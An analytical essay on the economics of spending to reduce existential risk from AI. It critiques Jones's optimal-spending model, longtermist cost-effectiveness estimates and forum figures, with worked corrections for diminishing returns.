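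Shulman and Thornley cautiously estimate that a package costing less than $400 billion would remove about 5 percent of the risk. That estimate is therefore close to the limit of what Jones allows, and their preferred estimate of 27 percent is far above it. Their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, so the comparison is loose. But none of Jones's cases represents the view that the first tens of billions of dollars would remove a noticeable share of AI risk.

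### The published results

The baseline case has a 1 percent risk, a ten-year period and a life worth $10 million. The best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a total risk of 0.67 percent. The table gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time. The last column, calculated from his figures, is the ratio of average to marginal efficacy at the best level of spending.

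| Case | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains | Average ÷ marginal efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% | 1.8 |
| Baseline risk 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% | 1.4 |
| Baseline risk 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 2.5 |
| A fifth of the risk removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% | 1.2 |
| Four fifths removable (φ = 0.8) | 20.8% | 0.39% | 2.2 |
| Spending less effective (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% | 1.1 |
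| Spending more effective (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% | 3.2 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 1.4 |
| Life worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 2.2 |
| Danger lasts 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 1.4 |
| Danger lasts 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 2.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% | 3.3 |

Optimal spending falls whether ξ, the effectiveness of spending, goes up or down, because less is worth spending if money barely reduces the risk, and a smaller amount removes most of the avoidable risk if money reduces it a lot.

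Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn evenly from ranges: a risk of 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, a life worth $5 million to $15 million, and a period of 5 to 20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The average rose to 18.4 percent when he counted one future generation, and to 20.7 percent when he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent. These averages depend on the ranges, which he chose by judgement.

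These figures come from the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat the baseline parameters and simulation averages, and the abstract of the published chapter, Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, keeps the conclusion about 1 percent of GDP. A problem with the cost side of the calculation changes the answer a great deal but doesn't affect the shape of the curve.

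### The average dollar and the last one

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. In the baseline, this removes a third of the risk, an average of 21 percent per year of GDP spent. The first dollars remove risk at a rate of 35 percent per year of GDP and the last at 12 percent, so the average dollar at the optimum removes about 1.8 times as much risk as the last.

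A finance ministry that relied on the average return would keep spending past the best level. The error would be larger where spending is very effective, because most of the removable risk would be gone before the last dollar was spent. With ξ at 0.8, the average overstates the return on the last dollar more than threefold.

The model is also useful for deciding when to spend nothing. Jones shows that zero is best when the first dollar already costs more than it brings, which happens roughly when

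ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Willingness to pay (WTP) here is the value of the removable risk as a share of a year's GDP. In the baseline, WTP is 60 percent and ξ × T is 5, so their product is 3 and some spending is worthwhile. The product would be 0.6 if φ or ξ were a fifth as large, and 0.3 if the baseline risk were 0.1 percent. In both cases the best spending would be zero, even though money could still reduce the risk.

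### A price for the whole risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to eliminate that risk.

The first answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose advanced AI raises growth to 30 percent a year and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner accepts a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction. If consumption loses its value somewhat faster, so that wellbeing can never exceed a fixed limit, the planner accepts only 0.28 percent. (The text of the paper gives this as 0.0028 percent, but the number in its table is a probability of 0.0028.)

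Society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of consumption a year to remove the whole risk from AI. Because this is the price of removing all of the risk, it doesn't depend on how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish. Two governments could agree on it and still disagree about the value of spending another dollar, if one thought safety research had nearly run out of useful things to do and the other thought it had barely started.

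The value of removing a risk limits total spending on it, because removing part of the risk can't be worth more than removing all of it. In his introduction, Jones values avoiding a 1 percent risk at $100,000 per person. This gives a limit of 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the danger lasts ten to twenty years, before accounting for how effective the spending is. Yet his baseline optimum is 15.8 percent a year for ten years, and it removes only a third of the risk.

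### The cost of ten years

The two numbers can't both be right, and the error seems to be in the model's calibration. Jones reduces the value of a life from 180 to about 122 years of income to account for discounting and for people being ten years older when the danger arrives. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is then worth 0.41 years of income but costs 1.58, nearly four times as much.

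Jones measures safety spending and the value of life in different units. On his returns curve, x is a share of the whole period's GDP, so when he sets α, a single year's GDP counts as x = 1/T. But he values life in single years of consumption, so his comparison counts ten years of forgone consumption as one. Measured in ten-year units, a life is worth 12.2, not 122. At the baseline, the first dollar spent on safety then brings a benefit of 42 cents, so the best level of spending is zero.

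Jones's comparison with Covid-19 supports the same conclusion. At a baseline risk of 0.5 percent, which he describes as roughly the Covid level, optimal spending in the model is 8.3 percent of GDP a year for a decade, or 83 percent of one year's GDP in total. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the pandemic. Jones also cites his earlier work with Hall and Klenow, which estimated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid Covid entirely, assuming it killed 0.44 percent of people. That figure is lower than the model's partly because Covid mostly killed older people.

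If the cost counts in every year, T drops out of the zero-spending condition, because a longer period means more years of paying as well as of work. The condition becomes ξ × WTP < 1, and the baseline value of ξ × WTP is 0.3. (The exact figure is the 0.42 above, because Jones's version approximates −ln(1 − ξ) by ξ.) Of the twelve cases in the table, only the one that counts a future generation still has any spending, at about 2.7 percent of GDP. A rough numerical integration over the ranges in Jones's simulations gives zero spending in about 85 percent of cases, compared with his 33 percent.

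None of this makes large spending unreasonable. For a ten-year period, correcting the units has exactly the same effect as dividing the baseline risk by ten, so Jones's results still hold for people who believe the risk is ten times larger than he assumed:

| Baseline risk | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 3.9% |
| 10% | 15.8% | 6.7% |
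| 20% | 23.2% | 12.0% |

With φ and ξ at 0.5, spending becomes worthwhile once the risk passes about 2.4 percent. Many people put the risk higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, though not all of the questions covered a ten-year period. But superforecasters, who have strong records on other forecasting questions, put it at 0.38 percent, according to Growiec and Prettner.

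The economist Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, quotes a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the survey's questions take an existential-risk perspective. Lashkari also asks whether a planner should maximise expected wellbeing when the probabilities are this uncertain. A planner who dislikes that kind of uncertainty might choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability, which would usually mean spending more.

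Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, quotes Jones as saying that people don't have to believe the risk is 90 percent before acting, and that 1 percent is enough to justify economically large measures. With the cost counted in full, 1 percent isn't enough on Jones's own curve, but it could be on a curve where early spending reduces risk more. At a 1 percent risk and a loss of 122 years of GDP, $1 billion is worth spending if it removes at least about one part in 38,000 of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate implies an average return about five times higher than that. The case for spending the next few billions depends on the steep early part of the returns curve, which Jones's formula leaves out.

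### What countries pay to avoid asteroids

Jones values extinction as the sum of 340 million individual American deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, the economist Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly but doubts that governments behave as if they valued extinction this way. She tests the assumption on asteroids, which could also kill everybody. A country that deflected one would protect other countries' citizens as well as its own.

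Chevalier puts the yearly chance of an asteroid disaster fatal to all or a large part of the United States at 2.4 in a million. She guesses that NASA's planetary defence work has halved this risk, cutting it by 12 in a million over ten years and saving about 4,080 expected American lives. The work cost at most $3 billion. If returns are constant, the government has acted as though an American life were worth about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for the same horizon.

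Chevalier's figure is the average cost of saving a life. If returns diminish, the last dollar saves fewer lives than the average dollar, so the decision to spend it implies a higher value per life. She notes this, but average efficacy would have to be about ten times marginal efficacy to close the gap. That isn't impossible, since the 2022 test that changed an asteroid's path may have achieved most of what can be done cheaply.

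She offers a few explanations for the low spending. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may be poor at weighing tiny probabilities. Countries also leave the cost to others. Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. She expects this problem to be worse for AI, because a country that doesn't restrain its AI development also profits from the technology.

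Free-riding directly affects the returns curve. Risk depends on what everyone spends, so if other countries did their share, the next American dollar would reduce risk by less. If they respond to American restraint by developing AI faster, that dollar might not reduce risk at all.

### Is safety underfunded a thousandfold?

The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's results to estimate how much the United States should spend. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) The post takes his range as 1 to 8 percent of GDP, which it converts to $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. By this estimate, the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times the roughly $100 million spent globally on AI safety in 2024. The upper dollar figure is too low, since 8 percent of American GDP is about $2.5 trillion.

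The figure for current spending is out of date. Philanthropists gave about $540 million in 2025, and safety's share of Anthropic's research compute may be worth more than $1 billion a year. If current spending totals $2 billion, the same range is 145 to 750 times that amount.

The ratio of optimal to current spending is also a poor guide to the value of the next dollar, so "underfunded 3,000 times" does not mean "3,000 times as effective". Even on Jones's published figures, the first dollar is worth only 4.2 times its cost, and the last dollar at the optimum is worth exactly its cost. The value of an extra dollar falls only about fourfold while spending rises several thousandfold, because his curve is almost straight until spending reaches several percent of GDP.

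On a logarithmic curve the two ratios do match, so if the best total is a hundred times the present one, the next dollar produces a hundred dollars of benefit. The best total is (p × k × L) / 0.69, where k is the share of the baseline risk removed by each doubling of spending. The table uses Jones's value of life with the units corrected, and spreads the spending over ten years.

| Share of baseline risk removed by each doubling | Best yearly spending, 1% risk | Best yearly spending, 10% risk |
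|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | $54 billion |
| 1% | $54 billion | $530 billion |
| 5% | $270 billion | $2.3 trillion |

All six amounts exceed $2 billion a year, so the claim that society spends too little is fairly robust to the choice among them. The claim that it spends a thousandth of what it should holds only in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, which assumes a 10 percent risk and a field that removes a twentieth of it with each of ten successive doublings. The middle of the table suggests that society should spend 25 to 250 times as much as it does. Jones's elasticity of 0.01 is close to the middle row, since it means that each doubling lowers the risk by 0.7 percent.

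Both curves depend only on total spending, so they treat money spent in the first year and the tenth as equally productive and set no limit on how fast the field can grow. Chuzeville, however, estimated that the field could responsibly use less than $1 billion in 2028. One percent of GDP divided among the 1,100 people who worked on AI safety in 2025 would be about $280 million each. Jones's model can support a large eventual total, but it doesn't show how large next year's budget should be.

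Much of the cost might be lost income rather than payments to researchers. In his Covid comparison, the "spending" was mostly lost output from people staying at home. The equivalent for AI would be income that people give up because companies develop or release systems more slowly, which could amount to hundreds of billions of dollars. His slides list slowing down and concentrating on narrow uses, such as medical research, among the possible strategies.

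Lashkari doubts that the model can separate the two kinds of spending, since most proposals for reducing catastrophic risk also affect how fast AI develops. A slower rollout has its own returns curve, and the lost income would depend on how valuable the delayed systems were.

Safety spending must achieve more to be worthwhile for a philanthropist than for Jones's typical citizen, whose alternative is ordinary consumption. One commenter on the forum post points out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life used in Jones's figures. At $5,000 each, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. To match that, counting only the 8 billion people now alive, $1 billion of safety work would have to cut the probability of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, more than 200 times the reduction from the first billion in Jones's baseline.

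## Correcting a threshold argument that assumes constant returns

An estimate of how much risk a billion dollars removes holds only at a particular level of spending. People who argue about safety spending often apply it to every budget, and the threshold rule, p ≥ C / (e × L), then gives the wrong answer.

### How the budget drops out

Suppose every dollar removes the same share of the baseline risk, ε. A programme that costs C then has an efficacy of ε × C, and its threshold is

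C / (ε × C × L) = 1 / (ε × L).

If each dollar reduces the risk by the same amount, the cost C cancels out of the threshold. In an invented case, each billion dollars removes 1 percent of the risk and the catastrophe would kill all 330 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the loss L is $3.3 quadrillion and the threshold is 0.003 percent. Anyone who puts the risk above 3 in 100,000 should then approve the programme, apparently whether it costs $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion.

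The 1 percent may be a fair estimate for the first billion dollars, but the argument relies on the unstated assumption that it also holds for the hundredth. At that rate, $100 billion would remove the whole risk, which is absurd.

### Thresholds on a logarithmic curve

Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty is one reason to use a logarithmic curve instead. A convenient version is

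e(x) = k × ln(1 + x/x₀).

x₀ is the money already spent and x is new money, so p is the risk without the new money. Doubling the total (x = x₀) removes 0.69 × k of that risk.

A programme that costs C is worth its cost as a whole if

p ≥ C / (k × L × ln(1 + C/x₀)).

The slope of the curve after the programme is k / (x₀ + C), so its last dollar is worth spending only if

p ≥ (x₀ + C) / (k × L).

For a very small programme, both formulas reduce to x₀ / (k × L), the constant-returns threshold. Below it, even the first dollar is not worth spending, as in Jones's condition for spending nothing. As the programme grows, the last-dollar threshold rises in proportion to the field's total spending. The whole-programme threshold rises more slowly because it also counts the early, more effective dollars.

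To match the invented case at the start, let k be 0.01 and x₀ be $1 billion, so that the first new dollars reduce risk at a rate of 1 percent per billion.

| New spending (C) | Risk removed, constant returns | Risk removed, logarithmic | Threshold, whole programme | Threshold, last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.69% | 0.0044% | 0.0061% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2.4% | 0.013% | 0.033% |
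| $100 billion | 100% | 4.6% | 0.066% | 0.31% |
| $1 trillion | Impossible | 6.9% | 0.44% | 3.0% |

Assuming constant returns gives a threshold of 0.003 percent for each of the first three budgets. At $100 billion, this threshold is 22 times too low for the programme as a whole and 101 times too low for its last dollar.

If the baseline risk is 0.1 percent, the $100 billion programme passes the threshold test because it averts an expected loss of $152 billion. But its last dollar averts only 33 cents of expected loss. From the last-dollar formula, the best budget is p × k × L − x₀, which is $32 billion here. Spending $32 billion averts $115 billion, for a net gain of $83 billion, compared with $52 billion for the full programme. The remaining $68 billion averts only about $37 billion.

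At a baseline risk of 5 percent, the programme passes easily, and so does its last dollar, which averts about $16. The best budget is then about $1.65 trillion, far more than $100 billion. At the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, the full $100 billion still passes, but only narrowly, because the last dollar averts $1.24.

The constant-returns threshold can therefore lead to the right decision when the risk is high. It leads to a wrong decision when the risk lies between it and the corrected threshold, and this gap widens as the budget grows.

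### Recomputing a published figure

To check a published argument of this kind:

1. Find out whether the efficacy it quotes is an average over a programme or the effect of the next dollar.
2. Find the scale: how much money the figure covers, and how much people had spent before.
3. Identify the curve. An argument that quotes one cost per unit of risk and never mentions scale has assumed constant returns.
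4. Solve for k and recompute both thresholds at the budget under discussion. If a programme of size S removes e(S) on average, k is e(S) / ln(1 + S/x₀). If the next dollar removes m, k is m × x₀.
5. Repeat the calculation with other curves.

The first step matters because the mistake can go either way. In the invented case, the $100 billion programme removes 4.6 percent of the risk, or 0.046 percent per billion. A critic who applied this average to a $1 billion programme would conclude that it needed a baseline risk of at least 0.066 percent. The correct threshold is 0.0044 percent, a fifteenth as much, because the first billion removes much more risk than the average billion.

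The fifth step matters most when the estimate describes a small programme and the decision concerns a large one. Each curve in the next table starts at 1 percent per billion dollars and runs to $100 billion. The isoelastic curves use the same x₀ as the logarithm. The saturating curve assumes that spending can never remove more than half of the risk.

| Curve | Risk removed by $100 billion | Threshold, whole programme | Threshold, last dollar |
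|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Saturating (φ = 0.5) | 43% | 0.007% | 0.022% |
| Isoelastic, η = 0.5 | 18% | 0.017% | 0.030% |
| Logarithmic | 4.6% | 0.066% | 0.31% |
| Isoelastic, η = 2 | 1.0% | 0.31% | 31% |

Without the assumption of constant returns, the last-dollar threshold ranges from 0.022 to 31 percent. An estimate for the first billion dollars is almost no use for judging the hundredth billion without evidence about how returns diminish.

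Expert estimates are much more useful when they are made for the programme's actual size. If experts judged directly that $100 billion would remove 4.6 percent of the risk, the whole-programme threshold would be 0.066 percent on every curve. Only the last-dollar threshold would still depend on the curve's shape, at 0.12 percent with η = 0.5, 0.31 percent with logarithmic returns and 6.6 percent with η = 2. Governments should therefore ask experts what the full programme would achieve, and then what half of it would achieve, to gauge that shape.

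### When the shortcut is safe

Constant returns are a good approximation for a programme that is small relative to past spending. On the logarithmic curve, the last-dollar threshold is 1 + C/x₀ times the constant-returns threshold. A $10 million grant in a field that has already spent $1 billion adds 1 percent to total spending, so its last-dollar threshold is 1 percent higher than the constant-returns threshold, and its whole-programme threshold is 0.5 percent higher. For a programme that adds 10 percent, the thresholds are 10 and 5 percent higher. These errors are trivial compared with the uncertainty in p or k. But for a programme that doubles total spending, the thresholds are 100 and 44 percent higher.

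The shortcut requires a marginal efficacy, however. A funder who uses the field's average will be wrong even for a tiny grant.

The correction also requires each funder to include in x₀ what it expects others to give. If a hundred funders each add 1 percent to the field at about the same time, each can treat returns as constant and find that its own grant passes the threshold. But together they double the field, so the last one faces a threshold twice as high as the one it calculated.

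### Greaves and MacAskill on strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is roughly the view that the far-future effects of today's actions matter most. Greaves and MacAskill defend it in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), partly with cost-effectiveness estimates for work on risks from AI, pandemics and asteroids. They compare each estimate with the one for distributing bednets against malaria, which they estimate saves 0.025 lives per $100.

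In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe from AI over the coming century, which they call highly conservative. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, an absolute reduction of 0.001 percentage points. They calculate that each $100 would "on average" save a trillion lives on their main estimate of 10²⁴ expected future people, and 100 lives on their most restricted estimate of 10¹⁴. The 1 percent is a judgement, and they say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates.

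A 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* used the same 0.001 points and assumed, for simplicity, that the impact of grants is "approximately linear in amount spent". It concluded that an imaginary donor, Shivani, could save 100,000 expected lives by giving $10,000. The critical essay *Against Longtermism* reprints this passage, including the linear assumption. Elsewhere, though, the draft treats diminishing returns as the general rule, and argues on that basis that good opportunities to improve the far future remain because other people have neglected it.

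The 2021 version replaces the assumption with an argument. Greaves and MacAskill call it "approximately correct" to credit Shivani's donation with a proportional share of what $1 billion achieves. They concede that returns might increase with scale, which would make a small donation worth less than its share, but think fairly strongly diminishing returns are much more likely.

With diminishing returns, Shivani's $10,000 is worth more than its proportional share of the billion only if she gives it early. Suppose the field had already spent $100 million before the billion. "The Case for Strong Longtermism" describes Open Philanthropy as the only major foundation focused on the problem and puts its spending at under $30 million a year, so $100 million is somewhat more than three years of that spending. If returns are logarithmic, her $10,000 is worth 4.2 times its proportional share if she gives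 it before the rest of the billion, and 0.38 times if she gives it after.

A donor giving now would probably be giving after the first billion dollars. Philanthropists gave about $540 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give three times that in 2026. If the first billion removed 1 percent of the risk, the second would remove 0.27 percent on the same logarithmic curve, or 0.55 percent if marginal efficacy fell in inverse proportion to the square root of total funding. The 2021 figure needs this correction before it is applied to new grants.

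The main conclusion still holds after the correction. Even on the restricted estimate, $100 for AI safety did 4,000 times as much good as $100 for bednets. On the logarithmic curve, the next $100 for AI safety would still save more lives than bednets until the field had spent about $1.7 trillion. With η = 2, that point would come at about $21 billion.

But the curve matters a lot for how much to spend. In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10 percent of its GDP on the best long-term projects, and say they aren't sure. That would be roughly $10 trillion a year, so on the restricted estimate and the logarithmic curve, AI safety alone would reach its limit in about two months.

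In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) point out that the standard argument for longtermism relies on cost-effectiveness estimates at or near the current margin, which don't show how fast cost-effectiveness would decline with far more money. They distinguish a minimal longtermism, which might redirect less than 2 percent of world GDP to risks from technologies such as AI, from an expansive one that would still hold if more than half of world GDP went to the far future. They think the expansive version may be true, but that the arguments for it are much more speculative.

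A larger estimate of the future population can outweigh diminishing returns. Greaves and Tarsney give 10¹⁶ future lives as a typical lower-end estimate, a hundred times the restricted figure. On the logarithmic curve, this raises the limit from $1.7 trillion to $170 trillion, or more than 80 years of spending 2 percent of world GDP.

### Asteroids and pandemics in the same paper

Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid figures compare the average return on a finished programme with the estimated return on the next one. NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which tracked asteroids near the Earth, had cost $71 million by 2012. Their main estimate is that it saved 500 million future lives per $100. Finding the remaining asteroids wider than 10 kilometres would cost at most another $1.2 billion and save about 300,000 lives per $100. They acknowledge that returns have diminished, and their figures imply a fall of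 about 1,700-fold.

The second programme would cost 17 times as much as the first and remove a hundredth as much risk, a steeper fall in returns than any logarithmic curve could plausibly produce. Returns fall this steeply because the survey had already found every asteroid of the relevant size in 99 percent of the sky, leaving only about 1 percent of the original danger. AI safety research probably has no definite end, as asteroid detection does, so the asteroid figures are a poor guide to how quickly its returns diminish.

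The two averages lead to different decisions on the restricted estimate. The finished survey saved 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets. The remaining search would save 0.00003 lives per $100, and they accept that it fails the comparison with bednets. A funder who judged the remaining search by the survey's record would approve it, even though bednets save about 800 times as many lives per dollar.

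The pandemic figure has the opposite problem because it is an average over a very large sum. It assumes that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 over the century by at least 1 percent. On the restricted estimate, that would save 0.02 lives per $100, slightly worse than bednets. If $10 billion counts as existing effort and returns are logarithmic, the first dollars would do nearly eight times better than average, saving about 0.14 lives per $100, well above bednets. The paper also describes $250 billion as the extreme upper end of the likely cost, and the spending as very broad rather than aimed at extinction.

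### Shulman and Thornley on government spending

Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic government could sustain. Their chapter is in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025).

Diminishing returns limit this overshoot only on some curves. On a logarithmic curve, the best total is proportional to L, so counting a thousand times as many lives raises it a thousandfold. In the invented case with a 0.1 percent risk, it rises from $33 billion to $33 trillion. On the saturating curve in the table above, it rises only from about $175 billion to $520 billion, because beyond that more money would achieve almost nothing.

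Shulman and Thornley avoid very large values of L by counting only American deaths. They cautiously estimate that a suite of measures costing less than $400 billion would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points. This is an average over the whole suite at its actual size, so it supports their conclusion about the suite without any assumption about the shape of the returns curve. A 0.1-point reduction is worth $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points makes the benefit about 8 times the cost, and a higher value of life and a lower discount rate raise it to over 20 times.

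The suite's last dollar is worth spending only if the ratio of average to marginal efficacy is lower than the ratio of benefit to cost. On a logarithmic curve, the cautious estimate of 0.1 points meets this condition only if existing spending exceeds about $215 billion. The preferred estimate of 0.5 points meets it if existing spending exceeds about $125 million, which it certainly does. Treating the suite as one field is crude, but the cautious estimate clearly can't justify every dollar, while the preferred one probably can.

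They nearly say this when they note that the most cost-effective interventions in the suite will have better ratios than the suite as a whole, since the least cost-effective must then have worse ones. About $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise goes to biological threats, mostly the Biden administration's proposed budget and a network for detecting new pathogens in waterways and wastewater.

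The AI portion, up to $10 billion, can be tested separately. Ord's estimate of a 10 percent AI risk per century is about 1.05 percent per decade. With the benefits valued as before, the $10 billion breaks even if it removes 0.15 percent of that decade's risk. If the field had already spent $2 billion and returns are logarithmic, the last dollar breaks even if the $10 billion as a whole removes 0.32 percent. Each doubling of total spending would then have to remove about 0.12 percent of the risk, which is modest if one accepts Ord's estimate.

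One reader with experience of government policy objected that a ratio of 1.6 isn't enough to justify action, because governments have overheads and can mismanage even cost-effective projects. Taxpayers may also prefer to keep the money. This is a fair objection to the cautious case, and diminishing returns strengthen it, but it is much weaker against a ratio of 8.

The policy Shulman and Thornley recommend doesn't depend on funding the whole suite. They want governments to fund every catastrophe-preventing intervention that passes a cost-benefit test, which leaves out the weak ones. The test should also apply to the size of each intervention. For example, the pathogen network would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, and a version covering half the sites might provide much more than half the protection.

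They add that a measure costing $1 trillion for 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition that shared the cost. The coalition's L is larger because it counts more people. On a logarithmic curve, a group of countries that values the loss at twice the American figure should spend twice the American total.

*How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* repeats their analysis with lower risks from a 2022 forecasting tournament. It finds that even these forecasts imply high spending if "sufficiently cost-effective" options exist, though its writer calls the post unsophisticated and hasn't checked the workings. Whether such options exist depends on the returns to spending. The lower forecasts reduce p, but working out how much spending they support still requires an estimate of e at the proposed scale.

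### Dollars per basis point

A November 2021 forum post asked how much effective altruists should pay for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points (one basis point) in existential risk. Answers ranged from $25 million to $100 trillion, largely because people were answering different questions.

| Dollars per basis point | Where it came from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million to $50 million | A guess at what longtermist funding can buy, after asking how much funding one would give up for a basis point | Marginal cost at 2021 spending |
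| $34 million to $340 million | Worked backwards from a belief that such grants are 10 to 100 times as good as global health grants | The assumption itself, restated as a price |
| $100 million | The price at which the person who asked would fund a project comfortably | A funding bar |
| $1 billion, "probably more on the margin" | A guess based on how hard it would be to scale up good projects | Cost after a large expansion |
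| $3.5 billion | 700,000 expected lives at $5,000 each | What a basis point is worth, counting people alive today |
| $20 billion | Inferred from an Open Philanthropy estimate for pandemic research | An upper limit on the cost of the last dollars |
| $70 billion to $100 trillion | The value of all future people under different discount rates | What a basis point is worth |

The asker gave figures that included $100 million but cautioned that they were very fragile, and a year later thought the true cost was probably higher. When a reader asked whether donors who planned to earn money and give it later should expect to achieve less, the asker replied that the figures were about willingness to spend at the margin, not absolute impact.

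Two answers need no correction for scale because they give a value, L per unit of probability, that doesn't depend on a returns curve. They set a ceiling on the price worth paying. It would be a mistake to treat $3.5 billion as the cost of a basis point, or to assume that every basis point will cost $100 million.

The asker mentioned a friend who did make the correction. The friend divided all the money available to effective altruists by the estimated remaining risk, applied a discount for the difference between average and marginal projects, and reached a similar or slightly smaller price.

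Another participant gave enough numbers to draw a curve. Assuming that effective altruists had $50 billion, this participant estimated the risk over the next hundred years at 10 percent if they kept all the money, 10.13 percent if they lost $2 billion, 10.35 percent if they lost $5 billion, 10.8 percent if they lost $10 billion, 12 percent if they lost $20 billion and 17 percent if they lost everything. The table treats these losses as successive parts of the budget.

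| Part of the $50 billion | Risk removed, percentage points | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|
| First $30 billion | 5.00 | $60 million |
| Next $10 billion | 1.20 | $83 million |
| Next $5 billion | 0.45 | $111 million |
| Next $3 billion | 0.22 | $136 million |
| Last $2 billion | 0.13 | $154 million |

The participant correctly chose the last figure, $154 million. Dividing $50 billion by the whole 7 points would have given $71 million, less than half as much. A logarithmic curve with x₀ at $10 billion matches all six estimates to within half a percentage point. The estimates are one person's guesses, and the participant warned that they might be quite wrong, but they show that a funder can get a curve instead of a single price by asking an expert a few questions.

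A price per basis point also leaves out the baseline risk. At a baseline of 10 percent, $100 million per basis point means that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk. Greaves and MacAskill also assume that $1 billion removes 1 percent of the risk, but their baseline is 0.1 percent, so their price is $10 billion per basis point. The two prices differ a hundredfold although they describe equally effective work.

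A conclusion that assumes constant returns can survive the correction. One commenter imagined a Manhattan Project for AI safety that cost $26 billion and cut extinction risk by only one percentage point. This would save people now alive for $325 each, far below the roughly $5,000 the best global health charities need to save a life. If the field had already spent $1 billion and returns are logarithmic, the project's average dollar is 3.4 times as effective as its last. The last lives saved would then cost about $1,100 each, so the project is still worth funding in full.

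*Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* cites a similar break-even figure. On this estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save lives more cheaply than GiveWell's top charities, even if future generations count for nothing. The post adds that another percentage point might cost "$100 billion+" and be only a fifth as cost-effective as those charities. A reader noticed that the figures conflict, since $100 billion is well below the break-even price. A fifth of the cost-effectiveness corresponds to about $1.2 trillion, so the writer may have meant $1 trillion. With that correction, the first percentage point could easily cost less than the break-even price and the second cost more, even though that price is the same for both.
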